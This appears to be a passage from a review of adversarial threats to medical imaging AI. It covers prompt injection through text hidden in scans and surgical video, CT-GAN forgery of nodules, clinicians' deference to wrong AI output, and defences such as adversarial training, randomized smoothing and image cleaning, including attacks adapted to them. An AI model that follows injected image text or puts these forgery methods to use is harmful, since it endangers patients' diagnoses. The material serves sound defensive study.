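There appears to be no public record of anyone using a computed perturbation on a real patient's image to mislead a medical model, or of a criminal forging a patient's scan with a neural network. Cosmos' *Researchers warn medical AI is vulnerable to attack* reported that the researchers, writing in *Science* in 2019, knew of no such attack in health care. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2019) wrote that adversarial examples had yet to make a significant impact outside research.

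Recent coverage of radiology security is about crimes other than image tampering. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) calls radiology departments particularly vulnerable and reports on new cybersecurity guidelines for them, but the threat in its headline is ransomware, which locks data until the victim pays.

The lack of known cases is only moderate evidence that attacks are rare. Ransomware victims learn of the attack because the criminals demand payment, but a perturbed scan looks normal, and a false sentence in a draft report looks like one of the model's ordinary mistakes. To detect the tampering, a hospital would have to compare the stored scan with an untouched original, and many have no reason to. However, fraud investigators do find falsified bills and records, so the absence of any known image case suggests at least that fraudsters have had easier methods.

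### Text in the image

Medical vision-language models can read text in an image, and they often act on it. An attacker who places text in the image needs no gradients or surrogate models. This method, called prompt injection, misled three models in the skin experiment.

Clusmann and colleagues ran 594 such attacks on four general-purpose models, using CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, tissue-slide and photographic images of 18 confirmed cancers. The injected text was an instruction to describe the organ as healthy. It appeared in the prompt, in the image or in another image shown just before.

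| Model | Cancers missed, no injected text | Cancers missed, with injected text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The researchers subtracted the cancers that each model missed without the attack and calculated an attack success rate of 33% to 67%. Faint or tiny writing worked about as well as large, clear writing on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but faint writing was much less effective on the two Claude models. Companies have since replaced all four models, but the newer ones in the skin experiment were no more resistant to a visible word.

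Every image showed cancer, so this experiment measured only missed findings. In *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models*, Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues (2026) measured false findings by asking ten models whether 600 brain MRI studies showed a tumour. When a false radiology report was visible in the image, all ten models reported a tumour in every healthy brain. With text too faint for people to see, the median model reported a tumour in 84% of healthy brains, compared with a median of 41% on clean images.

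Adding false text to a video can also mislead models. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) showed four models 100 short clips of operations and asked questions such as whether a sponge or a polyp was visible. With false text on screen throughout, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 80% to 50% and that of GPT-o4-mini-high from 65% to 24%. Text that appeared only briefly reduced accuracy less.

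They also tested false messages in both directions, using ten clips with bleeding and ten without. A false message that there was no bleeding cut Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy on the bleeding clips from 100% to 42%. A false message that there was bleeding cut its accuracy on the other clips from 70% to 3%. Text disguised as ordinary device information misled GPT-o4-mini-high as much as an obvious caption did, but the two Gemini models mostly resisted the disguised version. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues say the likely point of entry is the connection between the endoscopy equipment and the model.

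### Altering the anatomy itself

An attacker can also change what the scan shows. *CT-GAN* cuts a small cube out of a CT scan, uses a neural network to fill it with either a nodule or healthy tissue, and blends it back in. These forgeries fooled three radiologists almost every time. A lung-cancer screening model classified all 30 scans with added nodules as cancerous and missed the cancer in 26 of the 30 scans with nodules removed.

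The researchers then warned the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, including five with added nodules and five with removed ones. The radiologists still misread the scans with added nodules 60% of the time, down from 99%, and those with removed nodules 87% of the time, down from 94%. The 60% and 87% figures are rough because each comes from only 15 readings, with three radiologists reading five scans. The warning seems to have helped mainly with added nodules, which radiologists can at least examine.

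Forging a scan well takes skill. *CT-GAN* tested a simpler method, using software to paste ready-made nodules into healthy scans. A radiologist who knew to look for tampering identified all ten fakes, whose edges did not fit the surrounding tissue. But *CT-GAN* trained its own two networks on 888 free scans, needed only 26 hours on one graphics card for each network, and published the code.

### When a perturbation would be worth the trouble

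| Route | What it takes | Does the image look normal? | What a doctor reading the image would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed perturbation | Programming skill, and the model or a good surrogate | Usually | The correct diagnosis |
| Visible text | Almost nothing | No | The correct diagnosis, and that someone added text |
| Faint text | Little skill | Often | The correct diagnosis |
| Forged anatomy | A trained image generator | Yes, but it shows a false disease or hides a real one | The false diagnosis |
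| Another patient's scan | Access to a suitable scan | Yes | The false diagnosis, unless an older scan reveals the swap |
| False record or bill | Access to the paperwork | Yes | The correct diagnosis, if anyone looks |

The case for perturbations is that the other routes leave evidence. Software can search an image for writing, and an insurer can spot a swapped scan. Finlayson and colleagues note that retinal photographs, X-rays and skin images are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so a system could compare each new image with the patient's earlier ones. A perturbed image would pass that check because it is the patient's own. It also still supports the correct diagnosis, so an auditor would see no forged tumour and might attribute a wrong answer to model error.

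An attacker has practical reasons not to choose an adversarial perturbation. They must know the model or find a good surrogate, and the pattern must survive windowing and resizing. It may also stop working when the supplier updates the model. Adding a sentence to the image requires no knowledge of the model, and a forged nodule works on any model that recognises nodules. Where a radiologist reads every scan, a perturbation also achieves less than a forgery. The radiologist still sees the true image and can correct the model's draft report, so the attack succeeds only if they trust the draft more than the scan.

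## Would a clinician notice the false finding?

Clinicians would often notice the false finding, but not reliably. Radiologists and pathologists correct many wrong AI outputs, but in most experiments with deliberately wrong outputs, some readers abandoned a correct reading. Omitted findings are especially hard to catch. A fabricated finding can harm the patient even when the reader doubts it.

### The case for relying on the reader

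A perturbed chest X-ray still shows the patient's actual condition, unlike the forged scans in *CT-GAN*. A radiologist who reads the image independently should notice if the model's draft report describes disease in healthy lungs or omits a collapsed lung, and correct the text.

Results from ordinary use support this. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) studied 11,980 X-ray readings that radiologists made in live care with AI drafts. Documentation became 15.5% more efficient, and radiologists' ratings of the reports' accuracy did not change. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists lost accuracy after seeing the AI's answer in 0.6% of observations and adopted a wrong answer in 0.2%.

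These rates cover all readings, and the AI was right in most of them. If the AI had been wrong in 4% of the pathology observations, for example, the 0.2% would mean that pathologists adopted one in twenty of its wrong answers. An attacker makes the output wrong on purpose, so the rate that matters is the share of wrong outputs that readers accept.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Radiologists can rate many images incorrectly when an AI suggestion is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the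 suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

People also defer to wrong advice from other people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which inaccurate advice lowered accuracy whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human.

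Reading the image first seems to protect radiologists from wrong AI recommendations less than one might expect. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a study led by Filippo Pesapane, in which six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's recommendations by one BI-RADS category. When the recommendation came first, the radiologists followed the altered ones in 36.1% of cases. When they read the mammogram first, they revised a correct assessment towards the wrong recommendation in 33.9%. Some of the agreement when the recommendation came first may be coincidence, since a one-category shift is small enough that a reader might have chosen the same category unaided. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane nonetheless advises trainees to form their own reading before they open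 the AI's.

None of these experiments used a written report. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra et al., 2024) came closer to the situation an attack would create. One qualified radiologist and two trainees wrote reports on 20 chest CT scans, starting either from a standard normal template or from a simulated AI draft. The researchers had used GPT-4 to insert one to three errors, including fabricated and missed findings, into half of the drafts. The median reporting time was 435 seconds with drafts and 573 with the template. The final reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors with drafts and 0.38 with the template, a difference that could easily be chance.

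This is the best evidence that radiologists can correct a wrong draft, but only about 15 of the reports began from a draft with planted errors. Four of the seven researchers worked part-time for a company that sells radiology AI. The study would need to be repeated on a much larger scale before a hospital could rely on the result.

Whether a report gets corrected may also depend on who reads it. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists reviewed AI-written reports, and at least two made the same correction in only 74 of 369 cases. Many corrections may have been matters of judgement, since the radiologists agreed even less often on how to correct reports written by people.

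### Where the saved time comes from

A draft could save time because the radiologist types less, which is harmless, or because the radiologist looks at the image less. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) gives some support to the first explanation. A bare label such as "pneumothorax" saved readers almost no time because they still had to find and describe the abnormality. A full draft saved them a lot, although they still confirmed every finding. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) reports that an editable AI report cut the average time to read a CT scan and write the report from 26.25 to 13.13 minutes.

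In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on brain scans. Their average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds when they used software that only marked suspicious places. Less typing cannot explain that drop, so they must have spent less time examining or deciding. On average they still found more aneurysms with the software (97%) than without it (88%), but several remarked that such software encourages complacency.

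Eye-tracking data also support this. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support spent more time on suspicious areas of a mammogram and less on the rest of the breast. This made them more accurate overall, but searching this way makes it easier to miss a tumour that the AI left unmarked.

Clinicians may also become less vigilant the longer they use an AI tool. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists who read 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. In the first year after the hospital system introduced an AI tool, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it reported. By the second year, they rejected 12%. They may have learned that the tool was usually right or started checking less carefully, and the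 data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Either way, they would be less sceptical of a fabricated clot in the second year than in the first.

### Omitted findings

A reader can check "8 mm nodule in the right upper lobe" by looking there. If the draft omits a nodule, the reader has to search the whole scan to find it. The software in Acosta's experiment highlighted every abnormality in the draft, true or false, so a fabricated nodule stood out, while a missed one left only the usual wording for normal findings.

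*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether readers miss cancers that AI has missed. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, assessed 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. On the 14 cancers that the product had missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%. Their fixation rate also fell slightly, from 0.47 to 0.44 per second, or about one fewer fixation in a 30-second reading. Because this change is small compared with the drop in sensitivity, some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it.

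Those were cancers that a good product misses, and many were probably faint, but an attacker could hide an obvious one. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing this in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. They chose the AI's answers and labelled four chest X-rays with lung cancer "normal". The radiologists almost always caught these cancers without AI, failing to recommend a follow-up CT for only 2.7% of them. That rate rose to between 20.7% and 33.0% with the false label, depending on how the result was presented. The rates are rough because they rest on five radiologists reading four X-rays.

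The table lists these results beside those for fabricated findings, all as error rates. In Kim's study, an error is any rating other than "certainly not present" for an artery the software had wrongly marked.

| Study | Readers | AI's error | Reader errors without AI | Reader errors with wrong AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein and colleagues | 5 radiologists | Cancer omitted | 2.7% | 20.7% to 33.0% |
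| Taib and colleagues | 10 screening readers | Cancer omitted | 29% | 61% |
| Bernstein and colleagues | 5 radiologists | Cancer fabricated | 51.4% | 80.5% to 86.0% |
| Taib and colleagues | 10 screening readers | Suspicious area fabricated | 79% | 61% |
| Kim and colleagues | 3 trainees | Aneurysm fabricated | 37% | 77% |
| Kim and colleagues | 3 senior neuroradiologists | Aneurysm fabricated | 37% | 37% |

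Pathologists showed the same weakness on a smaller scale. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight pathologists read 115 biopsies of the larynx with and without AI. AI assistance raised the share of invasive cancers they recognised from 82.7% to 88.8%. But in 19 of 312 assisted readings of cancer slides, the pathologist failed to recognise the cancer, as the AI had, and in five of those the pathologist had made the right diagnosis unaided. The software had marked these wrong answers as low-confidence, and the less experienced pathologists followed them anyway. An attack might remove that warning, since GPT-4.1 gave its wrong answer with high confidence in the X-ray example described earlier.

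We can learn little about omission from figures on real use. The radiologists whom Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed agreed with 97% of the tool's negative results, but this doesn't show whether they deferred to it. If one scan in ten shows a clot and the tool performs like the published average, detecting 88% of clots and correctly marking 86% of healthy scans as negative, only about 1.5% of its negative results are wrong. Radiologists who disagreed with 3% could therefore have caught every miss, or very few of them.

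### Fabricated findings

The evidence on fabricated findings conflicts. On normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, Taib's readers did better with the AI than without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such mammogram. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it unaided, but only two did so with AI, although the AI had placed three marks. Those marks had suspicion scores of 35% or less, which made them easy to dismiss. A drafted report usually states a nodule as fact, so it may be harder to dismiss. The readers also always worked unaided first, so some of the improvement may come from having seen the mammograms before.

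Bernstein's radiologists, by contrast, recommended a follow-up CT in 51.4% of readings of eight cancer-free X-rays without AI, and in at least 80.5% when the AI label was "abnormal". The rate stayed at or above 80.5% even when a box around the supposed abnormality showed them where to check. Recommending one more scan is an easy precaution, so their answers do not prove that they believed there was a cancer.

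In Kim's study, trainees with at most a year in neuroradiology rated far fewer healthy arteries "certainly" normal after the software had marked them, and they recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times instead of 9. The senior neuroradiologists' ratings did not change. Pathologists corrected all three slides that the laryngeal software wrongly labelled as cancer.

Noticing the error may not protect the patient. Two of Kim's radiologists said they would feel compelled by the legal risk to follow up a finding the AI flagged, even if they doubted it. Bernstein's radiologists recommended follow-up on the cancer-free X-rays more often when they believed the AI's result would stay in the patient's file (86.0%) than when they believed the researchers would delete it (80.5%). In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainees received wrong AI estimates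 of breast cancer risk. When they had put the case in the right BI-RADS category, they still changed management to follow the AI 19.4% of the time.

### Does the model's explanation help?

An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, though it gives the reader more to check. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study by Song and colleagues in which ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases with suggestions from OpenAI models. Better rationales made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions but raised the odds of accepting incorrect ones by 71%. In one case, the model gave a well-argued rationale for a wrong diagnosis of synovial sarcoma, a rare cancer, and four of five readers accepted it. More expert readers were less easily persuaded.

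In *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, Spitzer and colleagues found that step-by-step explanations helped physicians rely on a model appropriately, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice.

Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the model's output, roughly halved the rate at which Pesapane's radiologists followed altered recommendations, to 17.8%. However, the heatmap round was the last of three with the same mammograms. The researchers had also changed only the recommendation, so the heatmaps presumably still reflected the unaltered image, whereas after an attack they would come from the perturbed one. Explanations helped much less in a study by Jabbour and colleagues, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Clinicians who saw systematically biased predictions were 61.7%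 accurate without explanations and 63.9% accurate with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

A model's written reasoning may not describe what produced its answer. In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) asked six models questions about chest X-rays and altered the text or the image in controlled ways. They rated whether the reasoning was clinically accurate, whether it correctly identified what had led to the answer (attribution), and whether its confidence was appropriate. On attribution, proprietary models scored 25.0% and open-source models 1.4%. A model could answer accurately and still explain its answer badly. Text cues changed the explanations more than image cues did, and a model that mentioned a planted cue had not necessarily based its explanation on the X-ray.

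Moll and colleagues compared their automatic evaluator with four radiologists. It agreed with them well on attribution, moderately on clinical accuracy and hardly at all on confidence, so the attribution scores are the most dependable part of the result. *Beyond Accuracy*, by Zafar, Murali and Vashist, addresses a related failure, in which a model describes visual evidence even though its answer stays the same when the researchers replace the image with a blank one or one from another case.

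Even an accurate explanation of why the model reached its answer would not by itself expose a perturbation. The model generates its explanation from the same distorted features as its answer, so it could correctly attribute a pneumonia diagnosis to an apparent haze in the lower lungs. That explanation would help a clinician only if they checked the X-ray and found no haze there. For a missed finding, the explanation might be only "the lungs are clear", which gives the clinician no specific area to check.

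### Where no expert reads the image first

In a triage queue, software decides which scans a radiologist reads first. The embolism tool that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied moved scans with a suspected clot to the top and showed an orange alert. Other scans kept their place and got a grey mark. If a perturbation hid a clot, the patient would lose priority and flagged scans would move ahead of theirs. With 20 scans ahead at ten minutes each, the wait would be more than three hours. Pulmonary embolism kills more than 30% of untreated patients and fewer than 10% of treated ones. A radiologist would still eventually read the scan, but with a grey mark beside it. A fabricated clot does less damage, since it mostly delays other patients by the time it takes to read one scan.

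In a clinic without a radiologist, nobody can make the independent reading that the containment argument depends on. The doctor or nurse can only compare the report with the patient's symptoms, which works better for a collapsed lung than for a small nodule. Some models also fabricate findings without being attacked, often enough that one caused by an attack could go unnoticed. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* found fabrications in 17.4% of reports from the model MAIRA-2 and 5.4% of MedGemma's, but only 0.3% of those from a third model, AIRead, and 0.1% of radiologists' reports.

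Such a clinic might still be better off with the model than without it. ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026) describes AI reports that identified 81.2% of the abnormalities that called for referral, compared with 59.4% for radiologists' reports. The AI's specificity was lower (81.0% versus 93.6%), and most of the thoracic radiologists surveyed did not consider the AI reports reliable enough to replace human ones.

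Patients who send a photograph of a mole to a chatbot are the least able to check its answer. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* warns that patients and clinicians may trust explanations that are coherent but misleading. If the chatbot wrongly reports a melanoma, the patient will probably see a doctor, who can examine the skin. If it calls a real melanoma harmless, the patient may not see a doctor, and then no clinician can catch the error.

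## Which defences help, and what do they cost?

Training a model on perturbed images helps most. In one experiment on eight types of medical image, it raised accuracy under attack from about 25% to 84%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by nearly three points. Voting over many noisy copies of an image gives a mathematical guarantee that the model's answer will not change, but only for perturbations much smaller than those attackers use. Cleaning an image before the model reads it stops some attacks, but can remove signs of disease. Researchers have tested most of these defences only against attackers who did not know about them.

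### Training on perturbed images

Adversarial training nests one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}_\theta(I+\delta,\, T,\, y_{\text{true}})\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the training examples. The inner problem is the untargeted attack, which PGD solves approximately. The outer problem is to adjust the weights so that the model answers correctly despite the perturbation. Training alternates between the two because each adjustment to the weights changes which perturbation does the most harm.

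Pramana and colleagues built their defence, SafeMed-R1, on this formula. They used a version of Qwen3-VL with 4 billion weights and 88,995 image-question pairs, four fifths of them for training. In the first stage, the model learned to reproduce correct answers, with perturbed inputs in half of the training batches. Models that write out their reasoning then went through a second stage. For each question about a perturbed image, they wrote several answers, another model scored the reasoning, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely.

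| Model | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B without medical training | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary medical training, answers directly | 95.4% | 26.1% |
| Ordinary medical training, writes out reasoning | 94.3% | 25.1% |
| Adversarial training, answers directly | 92.8% | 82.3% |
| Adversarial training, writes out reasoning | 91.5% | 84.5% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 2.7 points for the model that answers directly and 2.8 for the one that reasons. The direct model lost 4.8 points on OCT scans, which show the retina in cross-section, but gained 1.6 on photographs of the retina. Training also took 192 hours per image type instead of 144, on 16 high-end graphics processors.

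Whether this is a good trade depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a share $a$ of all images is perturbed. The two direct models then make equally many mistakes when

$$95.4(1-a) + 26.1a = 92.8(1-a) + 82.3a$$

which gives an $a$ of about 4.5%. If attackers perturb fewer than about one image in 22, the defended model makes more mistakes overall. Counting mistakes understates the value of the defence somewhat, because an attacker can choose the patient and the error. Even so, a hospital that reads its own scans would probably lose by the trade, while an insurer that receives images from clinics with a motive to alter them might gain.

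Pramana and colleagues conclude that written reasoning makes a model more robust, since their reasoning model did two points better under attack than the direct model. But the reasoning model had a second stage of adversarial training that the direct model did not, which could explain the lead just as well. Without adversarial training, the reasoning model did slightly worse under attack than the direct one. The second stage also rewards good reasoning whether or not the final answer is correct, so a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis could score well. That is a drawback in a clinic, because better rationales make readers more likely to accept wrong suggestions.

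### How hard was the test?

How much the 84.5% tells us depends on the attack used, and much about that attack is unclear. For training, Pramana and colleagues used five PGD steps of 0.002 with a limit of 0.01. Their appendix lists "input embeddings" (the lists of numbers into which a model converts its input) as what they perturbed, but their formulas add the perturbation to the image. For the test, they perturbed the image but don't report the limit or the number of steps.

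If the appendix is right, the model resisted an attack that differed from the one it was trained on, which counts in the defence's favour. That would also be surprising, because Malik and colleagues found that training the language part of a model to compensate for a fragile encoder made the model worse. If the formulas are right and the test reused the training settings, the model faced the same attack in testing as in training.

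The results for the undefended models suggest that the test attack was not very strong. In several earlier experiments, attackers with full access cut the accuracy of ordinary classifiers to almost zero. Here the models with ordinary medical training still answered a quarter of the questions correctly, about what guessing among four options would give. The attack seems to have made their answers close to random rather than reliably wrong. A stronger attack might therefore push the defended model well below 84.5%.

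The number of steps can make a large difference. In Schlarmann and Hein's experiment on everyday photographs, one step barely harmed the captions and 5,000 steps ruined them. Researchers could rerun the SafeMed-R1 test with hundreds of steps, raising the budget until accuracy reaches zero. If accuracy stays high when the attacker may change every pixel by any amount, the attack is faulty, since such an attacker could replace the whole image.

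### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing does not depend on how good a particular attack is. The software makes many copies of a scan, adds different random noise to each, puts the same question to the model every time and returns the most common answer. If a share $p$ of the copies gives the winning answer and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, no perturbation shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

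can change the outcome of the vote. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. In practice, $p$ is a cautious estimate from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.

The guarantee works because the noise is large compared with the perturbation. Noisy copies of the perturbed scan therefore have nearly the same distribution as noisy copies of the original, which limits how far the vote can shift. The worst possible perturbation of length $R$ would reduce the winning share to exactly one half.

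Take noise of 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and a winning share of 0.9. $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28, so $R$ is 0.32. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and an attacker who changes all of them by 2/255 makes a perturbation of length

$$\frac{2}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 3.04$$

The guarantee covers about a tenth of that, or a fifth of a grey step per value. More copies help only a little. Even if 100,000 copies all gave the same answer, the radius at 99.9% confidence would be about 0.95. Stronger noise would increase the radius, but reaching 3.04 with a winning share of 0.9 would require a $\sigma$ of 2.4, more than twice the range from black to white.

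Smoothing may still protect against larger perturbations, but the guarantee doesn't cover them. The guarantee also covers only whether the model's answer stays the same, not whether it is correct. A model that answers "no metastasis" to every slide would have unanimous votes and get the largest possible radius.

The vote takes a lot of computation because the model has to run once per copy. A model that takes two seconds per answer would need more than half an hour for 1,000 copies on one machine. Pramana and colleagues included smoothing in SafeMed-R1 but published no radii, and they describe its use on realistic medical workloads as an open problem. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023) points out that in CLIP-style models the user's list of labels defines the classifier, so a new list needs a new certificate.

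Two free-text reports rarely match word for word, so they must be sorted into groups before a vote on them is meaningful. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to this case. Another program assigns each answer to a class, such as harmful or harmless, or groups answers with the same meaning. The guarantee holds if that program's error rate has a known limit. For a chest CT, the classes could be "reports a nodule" and "reports no nodule", and the guarantee would then cover only that finding.

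Noise of 0.25 also shifts pixels by a typical 64 grey steps, enough to hide a faint finding. A model not trained on such images splits its votes, and a winning share of 0.6 gives a radius of only 0.06. The whole model could be retrained on noisy images, but *PromptSmooth*, by Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues, avoids this by learning the text prompts that a CLIP-style medical model compares with the image. According to the review *Taming Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), this keeps accuracy high at several noise levels and greatly reduces the computation. Better prompts raise $p$, which lengthens the radius, but the formula stays the same, so the gap between 0.32 and 3.04 remains the main obstacle.

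### Cleaning the image first

A hospital could instead process every image to remove perturbations before giving it to the model, which would not need retraining. *Medusa* tested four such methods against its own attack, which makes models report pneumonia on normal chest X-rays.

| Cleaning method | False pneumonia, LLaVA-Med | False pneumonia, LLaVA | Diagnostic detail at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
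| None (BiomedCLIP retriever, 8/255) | 66% | 57% | None |
| Random resizing and padding | 52% | 51% | Very small findings, if the image shrinks |
| Fewer grey levels | 55% | 51% | Faint differences in density |
| ComDefend (compression by a neural network) | 57% | 44% | Fine lines, such as the edge of a collapsed lung |
| DiffPure (noise, then reconstruction by an image generator) | 43% | 39% | Anything the generator considers unlikely |

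The first row is an inference, because the paper does not identify the retriever or the perturbation budget for these tests. With LLaVA-Med, the older attack ENS succeeded on 19% to 31% of X-rays after cleaning. Without cleaning, at 8/255, it succeeded on 31% with BiomedCLIP, 96% with PMC-CLIP and 2% with MONET, so BiomedCLIP fits best. If BiomedCLIP was the retriever, the best cleaning method blocked about a third of the successful attacks.

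Reducing the number of grey levels often doesn't erase a faint adversarial pattern. With 16 levels instead of 256, the levels are 17 steps apart on the original scale. If an attacker brightens a pixel by 8 steps, rounding usually either removes the change or increases it to 17 steps. Where the original values are spread evenly, 8 pixels in 17 change by 17 steps, so the average change is still 8 steps. The attack's combined effect on a linear classifier would be about the same as without the defence.

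Rounding can erase real differences in smooth areas. Sixteen levels across a lung window of 1,500 Hounsfield units are 100 units apart, so a haze that raises the density by 50 units may disappear. DiffPure's generator replaces the image with one that looks typical of its training data, so it could remove a small nodule or create a false finding by drawing one.

The *Medusa* test could not detect this harm, because all 100 X-rays were normal. Researchers could measure it simply by cleaning unattacked X-rays that show pneumonia and counting how many the system then calls normal.

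*When Background Matters* describes similar tests of MedFocusLeak, using random noise and ComDefend to clean the images. After cleaning, the attack scored about 0.51 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.32 on BioMedLlama-Vision, down from 0.75 and 0.68. An attack with no effect could still score 0.2 to 0.3, so cleaning may have removed most of the effect on BioMedLlama-Vision. For GPT-5 and Gemini, the researchers emphasise that the attacked images stayed similar to the originals, which does not measure whether the attack still worked.

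### Repairing the model and detecting attacks

Full adversarial training changes many weights, and a smaller repair would be cheaper. Chen and colleagues, who built the CoDA attack from ordinary processing steps, inserted one small matrix $W$ after a frozen vision encoder:

$$\tilde{F} = F + F\,W^\top$$

$F$ holds the features of all image patches, and training changes only $W$. The training uses clean images and aims to keep the answers correct, to give similar scores to two mildly altered versions of the same image and, in one variant, to copy how a second model relates the patches to one another.

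The repair raised accuracy on attacked brain MRI, X-ray and CT images, and the variant with the second model did better. Even so, accuracy remained clearly below its original level, especially on X-rays and CT. For X-rays, the second model was UniMed-CLIP, which was more accurate than the repaired model, Rad-CLIP, on attacked images (42.5% against 28%) but much less accurate on clean ones (58.5% against 85.5%). A hospital would need to know whether copying UniMed-CLIP makes Rad-CLIP worse on ordinary X-rays.

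In 2024, Han, Jin and colleagues published a lightweight repair called Rectify Adversarial Noise for a different threat, perturbed images and false captions in the data a model first learns from. With 20% perturbed training images, the repair raised the score for classifying chest X-rays from 80.2 to 81.8. It also raised the score of a model trained on clean data, from 81.2 to 82.5, so most of the gain was probably a general improvement. Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2026), in *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, also found that adjusting a small set of weights on a few examples improved robustness without harming performance across image types. Neither result shows that a model would resist a perturbation calculated against it.

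Detection methods try to flag suspicious images without changing the model. Ma and colleagues showed in 2019 that medical classifiers are easy to fool, but they also found that simple detectors easily recognise perturbed medical images. Another approach is to ask the model about the image before and after cleaning and raise an alarm if the answers differ. General-purpose models did poorly when used to inspect CoDA's images, which imitate routine processing.

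False alarms are the main drawback of detection. Suppose a detector catches 95% of perturbed scans and wrongly flags 1% of unperturbed ones. In a hospital with 100,000 scans a year, ten of them perturbed, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms and nine or ten true ones. Staff would probably stop checking the alarms after finding nothing wrong a hundred times in a row.

### When the attacker knows the defence

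Attackers can adapt to a defence, sometimes easily. Rounding an image to 16 grey levels, for example, leaves PGD without a useful gradient, because rounding usually removes a tiny change to a pixel. An ordinary PGD attack then fails, so the model looks safe. But an attacker can calculate the gradient as if the rounding were absent, or use a surrogate model that does not round. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* cites earlier research showing that many defences give false security by hiding gradients.

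In general, an attacker who knows that the hospital cleans images with a method $g$ and checks them with a detector $D$ can include both in the calculation:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{g}\left[\mathcal{L}(g(I+\delta),\, T,\, y_{\text{false}})\right] + \lambda\, D(I+\delta)$$

The first term makes the false answer likely after cleaning. If the cleaning is random, as with random resizing, the attacker averages over many random versions. The second term keeps the detector's suspicion score low, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Such an attack takes more computation than one that ignores the defence, and may need a larger perturbation budget. A defence can therefore still help, but only testing it against such an attack shows how much.

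| Defence | Did the test attack account for it? | What an informed attacker would try |
|---|---|---|
| SafeMed-R1 | Partly: the formulas compute PGD on the defended model | More steps, other attack methods, attacks on the reasoning |
| Randomized smoothing | No test needed within the radius | A perturbation longer than the radius |
| Cleaning (*Medusa* and MedFocusLeak tests) | No | Including the cleaning in the calculation |
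| Chen and colleagues' adapter | No: they reused images made to fool the unrepaired model | A new search on the repaired model |
| General-purpose models as inspectors | No | Searching for images that the inspector also accepts |

Pramana and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attacks on the reasoning itself, and they cite the cost of computation.

### Protection outside the model

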